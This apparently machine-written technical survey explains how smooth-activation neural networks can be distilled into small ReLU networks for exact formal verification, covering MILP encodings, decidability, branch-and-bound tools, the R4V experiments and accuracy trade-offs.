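# Distilling smooth-activation neural networks into small ReLU networks for exact verification

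## Why smooth networks defeat exact verifiers, and what a student network is for

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods that proves statements about what a trained network does on every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. The most exact verification tools handle networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z). Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many regions and the network is linear on each, so a program can in principle check the regions one by one. Many networks instead use a smooth activation, a curved, differentiable function such as tanh, sigmoid, GELU or SiLU. These networks don't divide into linear regions, so the exact methods don't work on them. One workaround is to train a smaller ReLU network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the smooth network,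 the teacher, and then verify the student.

### Networks, properties and complete verifiers

A feed-forward network passes its input x through a sequence of layers. In the notation of Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, layer l multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function σ to each coordinate of the result:

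z⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾x⁽ˡ⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾,  x⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(z⁽ˡ⁾)

The last layer does not apply σ, so its z is the output f(x). The weights and biases are constants after training, so σ is the only source of nonlinearity.

A property is a claim that a network's output f(x) satisfies a given condition for every input x in a given region. For an image classifier, the region might contain every image whose pixels each differ from a given photograph by at most some radius r, and the condition might be that the correct class keeps the highest score. The condition can be expressed as a single number h(x) that is positive exactly when the condition holds. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines h for a classifier as the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Verifying the property then means determining whether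 h is positive over the whole region. The smallest value of h in the region is called the margin.

A verifier either finds a counterexample or shows that none exists. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) calls an algorithm sound if its answers are always correct and complete if it always terminates. Here, a complete verifier, or exact verifier, is a program that is both sound and complete, so it returns a proof or a counterexample if given enough time.

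"Exact" refers to arithmetic on real numbers, but computers run networks in floating point, and the two can give different results very near a threshold. The organisers of the field's annual tool competition therefore reran every submitted counterexample in one fixed software environment and put those that violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ into a separate category, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

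### One ReLU as a whole-number choice

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is optimisation under linear constraints with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A ReLU fits into it without any approximation. Suppose the verifier has already worked out, by pushing the input ranges through the earlier layers, that the unit's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the unit simply outputs z, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs 0, so in both cases a linear equation describes it. The trouble comes from an unstable ReLU, one with l < 0 < u, which is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. For each of these the encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints on the output y:

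- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

The system has only two kinds of solution. When a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. When a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0.

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(2x − 1), and output y₁ − y₂. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. The input to the first ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, and the input to the second from −3 to 1. Both ranges include negative and positive values, so both units are unstable and there are four cases.

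| a₁ | a₂ | Inputs allowed | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | none (x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5) | – | – |
| 1 | 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | x | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1 − x | 0.5 |

The maximum is 0.5, so the property holds with a margin of 0.1. If the limit were 0.4, the same calculation would produce the counterexample x = 0.5. A cruder method, which lets a₁ and a₂ take any value between 0 and 1, needs only one linear program. But it gives an upper bound of 0.75 (at x = 0.5, where the first unit's relaxed output can reach 0.75), which is too loose to decide either case.

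With k unstable units there are up to 2ᵏ such cases, so each additional unstable unit can double the work. Solvers prune many branches early, as with the impossible second row above, but the problem is NP-complete, and Everett describes solve times as often prohibitive for networks of reasonable size. The Relusplitter benchmark deliberately makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network into an equivalent one in which formerly stable units are unstable.

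Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) applied this kind of optimisation to classifiers in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, and α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, still uses one of their formulations on smaller networks. Other tools use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which automates the search for values that satisfy a logical formula over, for example, real arithmetic. In such a formula, a ReLU is a disjunction: either z > 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It temporarily allows a unit's input and output to violate the ReLU relation, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when the repairs keep failing. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, also records combinations of unit states that it has found to be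 impossible. In the example above, it could record "first unit off, second unit on" and skip every later case containing that pair.

These methods have become much faster on small networks. The standard test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Its properties originally took from seconds to days to check, and some runs never finished. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, three tools settled all 186 instances within a time limit of 116 seconds each.

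### Why the encoding fails for a curve

A finite system of linear constraints cannot represent tanh exactly, even with binary variables. Fixing the binary variables leaves a polyhedron, a convex set with flat sides, so a system with k binary variables describes at most 2ᵏ polyhedra, however many continuous helper variables it has. To represent tanh exactly, these polyhedra would each have to lie within its graph. A convex set contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and the graph of tanh contains no straight segment, so each polyhedron could be at most a single point. Together they would cover only finitely many points of the curve. The same argument applies to sigmoid, GELU and SiLU.

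Linear constraints can still enclose the curve in a band. If the input range of tanh is cut into pieces of width w and the curve on each piece is replaced by a chord, the error is at most about 0.096·w². Pieces of width 1 leave an error of up to 0.096. Pieces of width 0.1 reduce it to about 0.001, but the verifier then has ten times as many cases per unit of input, and the error never reaches zero. A verifier using such bands can prove any property that holds by a large enough margin. When it fails, though, the counterexample it returns may be an input that gives a bad output only under the band, not in the network itself.

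How much is lost depends on the margin, which is how far the smallest value of h is from zero. Fine enough pieces will eventually prove that h is positive if it is positive throughout a closed, bounded region, and a fine enough search will eventually find a point where h is negative if a box of inputs contains one. The refinement goes on forever only when the smallest value of h is exactly zero. This is rare, but nobody can rule it out in advance, and even a tiny nonzero margin can require more computation than is practical.

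### The exponential function problem

Nobody knows whether an algorithm that does not rely on linear pieces could decide every case. This is an old question in mathematical logic. Alfred Tarski proved that statements about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and order are decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any such statement is true in finitely many steps. Whether this still holds when the statements can also include the exponential function has been an open question since the 1950s.

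Isac and colleagues proved that verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a rarer activation called NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1), is decidable exactly if Tarski's extended theory is. One direction is easy. The equation y = sigmoid(x) is the same as (exp(x) + 1)·y = exp(x), so an algorithm for arithmetic with exponentials would verify sigmoid networks too, and tanh has a similar translation. For the converse they had to build the logarithm out of activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

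sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x,

because the terms in ln(1 − x) and ln(1 + x) cancel. Once the logarithm is available, multiplication follows from ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, and a restricted form of the exponential follows from the two together. An earlier theorem of Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie shows that deciding the theory with this restricted exponential is enough to decide the full one.

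The converse depends on NLReLU, which hardly anyone uses, and Isac and colleagues list removing this dependence as future work. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh units, their theorem therefore shows that verification is decidable if Tarski's question has a positive answer, but not that it is undecidable if the answer is negative. The decidability result also applies to SiLU, which is x·sigmoid(x). The theorem does not cover exact GELU, which multiplies x by the cumulative normal distribution.

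Macintyre and Wilkie also showed that arithmetic with exponentials is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, is true. In March 2026, *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gave a simpler set of axioms for the theory and recovered the decidability result, still assuming the conjecture.

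The open problem matters less to an engineer who can accept a small error tolerance. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result that computing a network's output range to within a fixed tolerance is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks, the same complexity class as exact ReLU verification. Smooth networks lack a guarantee of an answer at zero tolerance, but with a small tolerance the main concern is computing time.

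### Verifying the smooth network directly

GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, runs directly on smooth networks, so any case for distillation has to address it. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN. It first encloses every activation between two straight lines and propagates these through the layers to get a lower bound on h. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise, GenBaB picks a unit, splits its input range in two, and computes tighter bounds for each half. It repeats this until every piece has a positive bound or time runs out.

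This scheme is called branch-and-bound. For ReLU networks it is the same case splitting as before, because one cut at zero leaves a linear function on either side. A tanh unit is still curved on both sides of any cut, so the program may have to cut it repeatedly. Shi and colleagues choose the cutting point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines. They compute these points once per model and store them in a lookup table. They also quickly estimate which unit's cut would improve the final bound most.

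They tested the method on fully connected classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, with a radius of 1/255 and 300 seconds per image. They first removed the images that simple bounds could prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample. The figures are the number of proofs out of 100 remaining images, and "4×100" means four layers with 100 hidden units each.

| Network | Without branching | With GenBaB |
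|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4×100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 6×200 | 39 | 50 |
| Tanh, 4×100 | 25 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6×100 | 6 | 10 |
| GELU, 4×100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4×500 | 27 | 39 |

Because of the filtering, these counts understate how well the tool does on ordinary images. But the networks are tiny by current standards, and the undecided share is large. On the first 100 MNIST test images, which were not filtered, GenBaB proved a 6×100 tanh network robust for 65. Attacks showed that the network could be robust for at most 94, so 29 images were neither proved nor refuted.

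Verifiers did better in the 2026 competition, though on different networks. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 instances of a benchmark with ReLU and sigmoid units, and 68 of 69 in a power-grid benchmark. In the power-grid benchmark, the predicting network uses ReLUs, and the smooth functions, including sines and sigmoids, come from physical constraints that the designers added after it. On small vision transformers, whose attention layers contain exponentials and divisions, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 instances. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200, but that result is somewhat suspect, because the benchmark's makers had filtered out most instances with counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not expose an unsound tool. ACT was also penalised for wrong or unsupported answers on two other benchmarks. None of the benchmark descriptions mentions a plain tanh or GELU classifier, so the competition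 provides little direct evidence about the networks that distillation is meant to help with.

As of 2026, small smooth networks can often be verified when the margin is large. ReLUs alone do not make verification easy. On two residual ReLU networks for CIFAR-100, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the same winning tool failed to resolve 40 of 200 instances within 100 seconds each. A student network is useful because it is small as well as piecewise linear. More tools can also verify such a network. Nine of the thirteen entrants resolved at least 95 per cent of the ACAS Xu instances, but only two did so on the power-grid benchmark, whose networks are larger as well as smooth, so the activations are not the only cause of the difference. A small ReLU network therefore makes it easier to confirm a result with several independent verifiers.

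### Replacing the teacher, or standing in for it

Knowledge distillation trains a student network by giving it the same inputs as a teacher network and adjusting the student's weights to shrink the difference between their outputs. This works partly because a classifier's scores for all the classes carry more information than the correct label alone. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced the method to turn large networks into ones that need less computation when deployed.

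Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, applied distillation to verification. Their teacher was DAVE-2, a network with 82,669 neurons that computes steering angles from camera images. The verifier Neurify ran for about 20,000 seconds on a single property of the teacher and returned "unknown". A student with 161 neurons took 30 seconds to verify, but its outputs differed from the teacher's by a mean squared error of 0.062. A student with 74,045 neurons reduced the error to 0.008 but took 5,000 seconds to verify. The teacher and students were apparently all ReLU networks, since Neurify is a tool for ReLU networks and ran on all of them, so the experiment is evidence about shrinking a network, not about replacing smooth activations.

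Shriver and colleagues meant the developer to deploy the student once it had passed verification. In this replacement use, the student runs in place of the teacher, so a proof about the student is a proof about the deployed network. The proof holds even if the teacher behaves very differently on some inputs. The teacher is only a training aid, and the student has to do its task well enough to be useful.

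In surrogate use, the teacher stays deployed, and people verify the student only to learn about the teacher. One of the competition's benchmarks has the same structure, with a physical system in place of the teacher. The α,β-CROWN team wanted to prove that a neural controller keeps a quadrotor stable, so they trained a shallow ReLU network to approximate the quadrotor's equations of motion, which made ReLU the only nonlinearity in the problem. Their tool then settled all 80 instances. However, each proof of stability applies only to the approximated quadrotor, not the real one.

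Transferring such a proof from the student to the teacher requires a bound on the difference between their outputs over every input in the region. The LinearizeNN benchmark tests this kind of bound for a ReLU-based controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on its centre line. The task is to determine whether the controller's output stays inside an error band around a piecewise-linear approximation. Nine tools settled all 60 instances, and in one instance the output left the band. Exact verifiers could already handle the network being approximated in that benchmark, but with a tanh or GELU teacher, the bound has to account for the smooth activations that the student was meant to avoid.

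## Choosing the student's architecture and fitting it to the teacher

To build a student, a developer chooses its layers and widths, picks inputs to query the teacher on, chooses a loss that measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's, and trains until the mismatch is small enough. Shriver and colleagues automated these steps in a tool called R4V ("refactoring for verification"). The architecture largely determines how long the verifier will take. The queries and the loss determine how closely the student follows the teacher, and on which inputs.

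### Layers and widths

R4V derives the student's architecture from the teacher's with three operations. "Drop" deletes chosen layers and adjusts the shapes of the layers after them. "Scale" multiplies the number of units in a layer by a given factor, and it can also shrink the input image. "Linearize" applies to residual blocks, which add their input x to a computed result f(x). It removes the added x, because few verifiers of the time could process the addition, and leaves f(x), which keeps its ReLUs despite the operation's name.

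None of these operations changes the activation function, so a developer with a tanh or GELU teacher also has to swap each smooth unit for a ReLU. Shriver and colleagues list a "replace" operation as future work.

The number of ReLUs the student needs depends on how sharply the teacher curves. The graph of a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer is a chain of straight segments, and each hidden unit can add one bend. If the chain follows tanh from −3 to 3 and meets the curve at points spaced h apart, the error is at most about 0.096·h². This is because the gap between a curve and its chord is at most h²/8 times the largest magnitude of the curve's second derivative, which for tanh is 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.77.

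| Width of each piece, h | Pieces from −3 to 3 | Bends | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 11 | 0.024 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 23 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 59 | 0.001 |

Each bend is an unstable ReLU if the verifier has to cover the whole interval. Beyond ±3 the student can stay flat, since tanh is within 0.005 of its limit. The counts are a little high because a trained student can put its bends closer together where tanh curves most, and the ends of its segments don't have to lie on the curve. Where the curve bends only one way, a chord lies on one side of it, so shifting the chord toward the curve by half the largest gap halves the maximum error.

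The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At h = 0.5, a grid over a box of side 6 has 12 cells for one input, 144 for two and about three million for six. The error inside each cell can grow too. Suppose we cut each d-dimensional cube of side h into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) and interpolate the teacher linearly on each. If M bounds the teacher's second derivative in every direction, the error is at most M·d·h²/8. To keep this bound fixed as d grows, h has to shrink in proportion to 1/√d, which increases the number of cells further.

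A grid is the right model only for a teacher that curves in every direction. The function tanh(w·x) curves only along w, even with a thousand inputs, so the same 11 bends approximate it as well as before. A deep student can also produce far more linear pieces than it has units. The input dimension therefore gives a worst case, and the actual requirement depends on how many directions the teacher curves in, which is usually unknown beforehand.

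Giving every smooth unit in the teacher its own chain of piecewise-linear segments would avoid the problem, but the resulting network would not be small. At h = 0.5, a teacher with 400 tanh units would become a network with up to 4,400 unstable ReLUs. Its later layers could also amplify the errors of the earlier ones.

Developers find the student's size by trial, and it can be surprisingly small. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained students to recognise top quarks from the sprays of particles they leave in a detector. One student with two thousand parameters matched a model with 2.1 million. But that student was a specialised transformer with the symmetries of particle physics built in, so a plain ReLU network might need more parameters for the same job.

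### The inputs on which to query the teacher

The teacher can label any input, so the developer doesn't need a labelled dataset. Shriver and colleagues recommend using the teacher's own training data where it is available, because the teacher's behaviour on that data reflects what it learned. R4V also lets the two networks receive different versions of the same input, such as a large image for the teacher and a small one for the student.

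If the inputs stay fixed, the developer needs to run the teacher only once. Agarwal and colleagues stored the teacher's outputs for 1.2 million training examples and never ran it while training a student. This doesn't work when the inputs are randomly altered during training. In *HACD*, Wang and Zhou (2026) made two fresh versions of each training image, one moderately altered and one strongly altered. They ran the teacher only on the moderate version, then trained the student to match that output on both. This improves accuracy because the teacher is less reliable on heavily altered images. It is a drawback when the student will serve as a surrogate for the teacher, because the student learns an answer on the strongly altered image that the teacher might not have given.

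A training set can also miss the region that a property covers. For a robustness property, it may contain a photograph but none of the nearby images, so a student can match the teacher on the photograph and differ from it on those images. When the student is used as a surrogate for the teacher, it makes sense to sample inputs from the property's region and label them with the teacher. A fine grid can cover the region when there are only two or three inputs, as in some control problems, but no practical sample can cover it when the inputs are thousands of pixels.

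Another approach is to find the inputs where the student does worst and train on them. *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2024) computes the worst-case discrepancy between the two networks, adds the inputs where the discrepancy exceeds a threshold to the training data with corrected outputs, and trains again. In the paper's example, the ReLU teacher has three hidden layers of 20 units and the ReLU student has two hidden layers of 5. On inputs between 0 and 0.5, one round of retraining reduced the worst-case discrepancy from 0.107 to 0.069.

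The correction adds a fraction of the largest gap to the student's old output. Because a gap is never negative, the formula as printed always raises the output, which helps only where the output was too low. Using the teacher's output as the new target would be simpler and would always correct the student in the right direction.

### The loss for numerical outputs and for classes

When the teacher t predicts a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, the student s is usually trained to minimize the mean squared error, which is the average of ‖s(x) − t(x)‖² over the training inputs. R4V trains the student on the teacher's outputs instead of the original labels.

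A classifier outputs a score, or logit, for each of N classes. Let t₁, …, t_N be the teacher's scores on some input and s₁, …, s_N the student's. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and dividing the scores by a temperature T beforehand makes those probabilities more even:

pᵢ = exp(tᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ/T),  qᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

The distillation loss is the cross-entropy between them,

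L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ,

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's scores for three classes are 6, 2 and 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, so the loss depends almost entirely on the first class. At T = 4 they are 0.60, 0.22 and 0.17, and the student gets a usable signal about all three.

As T grows, this loss turns into a squared error. Its derivative with respect to the student's score for class i is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. When T is large compared with the scores, exp(z) ≈ 1 + z, and therefore

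pᵢ ≈ (1/N)·(1 + (tᵢ − t̄)/T),

where t̄ is the average of the teacher's scores. (In the example with T = 20, this gives 0.383, 0.317 and 0.300, against exact values of 0.385, 0.315 and 0.300.) The same approximation holds for qᵢ, so

∂L/∂sᵢ ≈ [(sᵢ − s̄) − (tᵢ − t̄)] / (N·T²).

This is the derivative of

(1/(2N·T²)) · Σᵢ [(sᵢ − s̄) − (tᵢ − t̄)]²,

the squared error between centred logits, meaning scores with their average subtracted. Developers usually multiply L by T² so that the signal doesn't fade as the temperature rises. Centring costs nothing here, because adding the same number to every score changes neither the predicted class nor the difference between two scores, which is what a robustness property concerns.

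The temperature affects how well the student reproduces the teacher's scores for unlikely classes. If the student in the example gives the third class a score of −4 instead of 1 and gets the others right, the mistake adds only 0.026 to the loss at T = 1, but 2.8 in the high-temperature limit, including the factor T². A verifier searches for inputs on which some other class scores higher than the correct one, so a student meant as a surrogate should have accurate scores for the unlikely classes too. This is a reason to use a high temperature, or to use squared error on the centred logits directly.

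Many distillation recipes also train the student on the true labels. Agarwal and colleagues minimise (1 − α) times the ordinary label loss plus α·T² times the distillation loss, with α = 0.7 and T = 2. (They write the distillation loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from L only by a constant that doesn't depend on the student.) Labels are useful when the student will replace the teacher, because they can correct the teacher's mistakes. In their experiments, every student trained by the weakest teacher outperformed it. But a surrogate should reproduce the teacher's mistakes, and labels pull it away from the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong, which suggests setting α = 1.

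Other losses improve accuracy by no longer requiring the student to match the teacher's scores. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, Wang and Zhou treat each network's centred scores as a vector and compare only the directions of the teacher's and student's vectors. Doubling all the student's scores leaves this loss unchanged but doubles every margin. The method may suit a student that will replace the teacher, but a margin proved on such a student doesn't have the teacher's scale.

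A low average loss doesn't limit the largest error. If a student is off by 1 on one input in ten thousand and exact on the rest, its mean squared error is 0.0001. Chen and colleagues use the high-temperature approximation to argue that distillation also minimises the worst-case discrepancy, but minimising an average loss doesn't guarantee this. Their method has to search for the worst inputs separately.

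### Training and stopping

R4V trains the student with the same settings that produced the teacher. The published experiments used 50 or 100 passes through the data. Training can stop early when the error relative to the teacher falls below a threshold or when a time limit expires, but Shriver and colleagues ran every pass and kept the version of the student with the lowest validation error. Training took about 11 hours on average. In their largest experiment, the best version came from pass 37 of 50 on average, so an average of 13 later passes brought no improvement.

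Agarwal and colleagues kept the version of the student that best predicted the true labels on held-out data, which makes sense if the student will replace the teacher. If the student will serve as a surrogate for the teacher, the developer should instead keep the version that matches the teacher most closely. If no version is close enough, or the verifier can't finish, the developer changes the architecture or adds training terms that make the student easier to verify.

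### R4V on a car and a drone

Shriver and colleagues tested R4V on the steering network DAVE-2 and on DroNet, which has over 475,000 neurons. DroNet takes a 200×200-pixel greyscale image and outputs a steering angle for a drone and a probability of collision. Like DAVE-2, DroNet and its students apparently had ReLU hidden units.

Each of the ten properties for DAVE-2 starts from a test image and requires the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the human driver's angle if no pixel value changes by more than 2. DroNet has ten similar properties for steering and ten that require the collision prediction to stay the same.

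The experiments used four verifiers: Reluplex, Neurify, Planet and ERAN. The first experiment tested R4V on networks that a verifier could not process. Reluplex accepted only fully connected layers, so R4V dropped all five of DAVE-2's convolutional layers. Reluplex then proved all ten properties in under a minute each, but the student's mean squared error relative to the teacher was 0.062. ERAN couldn't process residual blocks in the mode used, so R4V dropped three parts of DroNet and linearized the remaining block. The student's steering error was 0.020, and its relative accuracy on collisions was 97.9 per cent.

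ERAN proved eight of the 20 DroNet properties. Shriver and colleagues count the other twelve as false, but some of them may be true. ERAN computes a range that is guaranteed to contain the network's outputs but may be too wide. The proof fails if any part of that range falls outside the permitted values, even if the outputs themselves do not.

The second experiment measured verification speed. With five of DAVE-2's layers removed, Neurify proved all ten properties in about 41 minutes each. On the original network, it had run for about eight times as long without settling any. Planet settled none of the 20 properties of the original DroNet within 24 hours each. After R4V removed most of the network and shrank the input to 10×10 pixels, Planet proved one property, refuted two, and ran out of time or memory on the other 17. The proof covers only the small images, so anyone who deploys the student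 also has to account for the resizing.

In the third experiment, Shriver and colleagues searched for a student of DAVE-2 that had a relative error below 0.01 and on which Neurify could settle each property in under three hours. They used a form of binary search, first cutting the network drastically, then restoring layers if the error was too large or removing more if verification was too slow.

| Layers removed | Neurons | Error relative to teacher | Result on the ten properties |
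|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 0 | 10 unknown |
| All but one computing layer | 11 | 0.062 | 10 proved, in seconds |
| Four convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 proved |
| Four fully connected | 81,345 | 0.008 | Neurify could not read the network |
| Two convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 proved, 3 unknown, 1 timed out |
| Two fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 proved |

The last network in the search, 0123456_9A, is named after the layers it keeps. It has 1.5 per cent fewer neurons than the teacher, yet Neurify checked it 3.6 times faster and proved every property. The network with two convolutional layers removed is smaller, but Neurify failed on four of its properties. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to verification time, and the choice of layers to remove matters. Of the 16 students tried, three met both targets. Current verifiers are much faster than Neurify, so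 this pattern is more useful today than the measured times.

The error target was loose. It allowed a student to differ from the teacher slightly more than the teacher differed from the human driver (a mean squared error of 0.008). The chosen network's error was 0.003, well below the target.

The 11-neuron student passed all ten properties although its error was 0.062. If the angles are in radians, this corresponds to a typical error of about 14 degrees, more than the 10 degrees that the properties allow. The student may have passed because its output barely depends on its input. A network that always steers straight ahead satisfies every property whose recorded angle is within 10 degrees of straight, and it is trivial to verify because it has no unstable ReLUs. The 161-neuron student and the student made for Reluplex had the same error, although the three networks differ greatly in size.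 All three have therefore probably learned little more than an average steering angle, though only a comparison with a constant output would confirm this.

Making a student smaller tends to make its function flatter, and flat functions satisfy robustness properties easily. An easy proof is therefore not evidence that the student matches the teacher. A developer who selects students only by whether they pass verification will tend to choose ones that have lost the teacher's behaviour.

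### Accuracy lost between a smooth teacher and a ReLU student

The cleanest evidence on how changing the activation affects accuracy comes from experiments that change only the activation and keep the architecture. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with GELU, substituted ReLU, and trained for one more pass through the data. Accuracy went from 51.49 to 51.55 per cent for a plain fully connected network, from 94.03 to 93.05 for a convolutional ResNet, and from 70.30 to 70.15 for MaxViT-Tiny, a vision transformer. The weights barely changed. A fully connected network trained with ReLU from the start reached only 46.6 per cent.

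Replacing GELU with ReLU harms performance more without the extra training. Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on five datasets in *λ-GELU*. They also tried a gradual replacement using the function x·Φ(λx), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This function equals GELU at λ = 1 and approaches ReLU as λ grows, differing from ReLU by at most about 0.17/λ. They trained normally for the first quarter of training, then raised λ steadily towards 160, where the largest difference is about 0.001. They then substituted ReLU, with no further training.

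| Network and data | GELU | GELU swapped for ReLU | Hardened gradually, then swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Adult (census records) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| DeiT-Tiny (transformer), TinyImageNet | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

On the Adult data, the gradual method lost its four points during the hardening, before the swap. With either method, the swap severely damaged the language model GPT-2's performance. Pérez-Corral and colleagues mention verifiers as a reason to want ReLU networks but didn't run one. DeiT and MaxViT keep their attention layers after the swap, so they don't become piecewise linear.

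In *Stochastic activations* (2025), models train with SiLU for most of the run and with ReLU for the last 5 to 20 per cent. The loss jumps at the switch but quickly recovers. *DeepShare* (2025) distils a GELU teacher into a ReLU version of the same network, using a temperature of 4 and switching the student's channels to ReLU a few at a time.

For image classifiers, then, changing the activation lowers accuracy by about one percentage point or less if some training follows. But the converted network is as large as the teacher. A developer could convert the teacher first and then shrink the ReLU copy with R4V's operations, which would also show how much each step reduces accuracy.

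Wang and Zhou provide the largest set of results in which the student differs from the teacher in architecture as well as activation. Their teachers include three transformers (Swin-T, ViT-S and DeiT-T) and MLP-Mixer, all of which use GELU in their standard versions. Their convolutional students are ResNet-18, which uses ReLU, and MobileNetV2, which uses a ReLU capped at 6 that is also piecewise linear. The figures below are the percentages of test images classified correctly for six of the twelve such teacher-student pairs.

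| Teacher → student, data | Teacher | Student without distillation | Ordinary distillation | Wang and Zhou's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T → ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 89.3 | 74.0 | 78.7 | 85.0 |
| ViT-S → ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 92.0 | 74.0 | 77.3 | 84.8 |
| ViT-S → MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 92.0 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| Mixer → MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 87.3 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 84.2 |
| Swin-T → ResNet-18, ImageNet | 81.4 | 69.8 | 71.1 | 72.8 |
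| DeiT-T → MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 72.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 72.9 |

With Wang and Zhou's method, the CIFAR-100 students are 3 to 7 points less accurate than their teachers. On ImageNet, they range from almost 9 points below to slightly above. Ordinary distillation does much worse on CIFAR-100 and twice leaves the student less accurate than one trained without a teacher. Part of that gap may come from different training settings, because most of the baseline figures are from earlier papers. When Wang and Zhou repeated ordinary distillation for the first teacher-student pair under their own settings, the student reached 79.7 per cent, 5.3 points below the result with their method.

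These students are also far too large for exact verification. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, roughly three to four times as many as the CIFAR-100 networks that were already difficult for the best verifier of 2026.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of fidelity. If a teacher is right on a fraction a of the test images and a student on a fraction b, both are right on at least a + b − 1 of them, and they disagree on at least |a − b|. Swin-T and ResNet-18 therefore agree on between 74 and 96 per cent of CIFAR-100 images. For DeiT-T and MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, where the accuracies are nearly equal, the range is 45 to 99 per cent. Wang and Zhou don't report the actual agreement rates.

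Measurements suggest that some disagreement between student and teacher always remains. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measures how often a student and teacher with the same architecture choose the same class. Agreement fell short of 100 per cent across datasets and training-set sizes, even though the student could have copied the teacher exactly. A smaller student with a different activation is unlikely to agree more often.

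Few published experiments combine a smooth teacher with a ReLU student small enough to verify. *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (2026) comes close. The teacher has 2.6 million parameters and assigns a probability to each particle collision. It uses a design called RealNVP, whose standard form contains exponentials. The student has two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each and 7,937 parameters in total, which implies 57 inputs. It is meant to run on a fast chip in under a microsecond.

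*Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) uses an even smaller student, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Its teacher is TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tabular data. The classification student ends in a sigmoid, but a verifier can ignore it and check the score that enters it, because a sigmoid preserves the order of scores. The paper compares the student with the teacher by "retention", the student's accuracy divided by the teacher's. Even with a retention of 100 per cent, the two could often disagree, because two classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time may agree on only 80 per cent of inputs.

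## Training the student so that a verifier can finish

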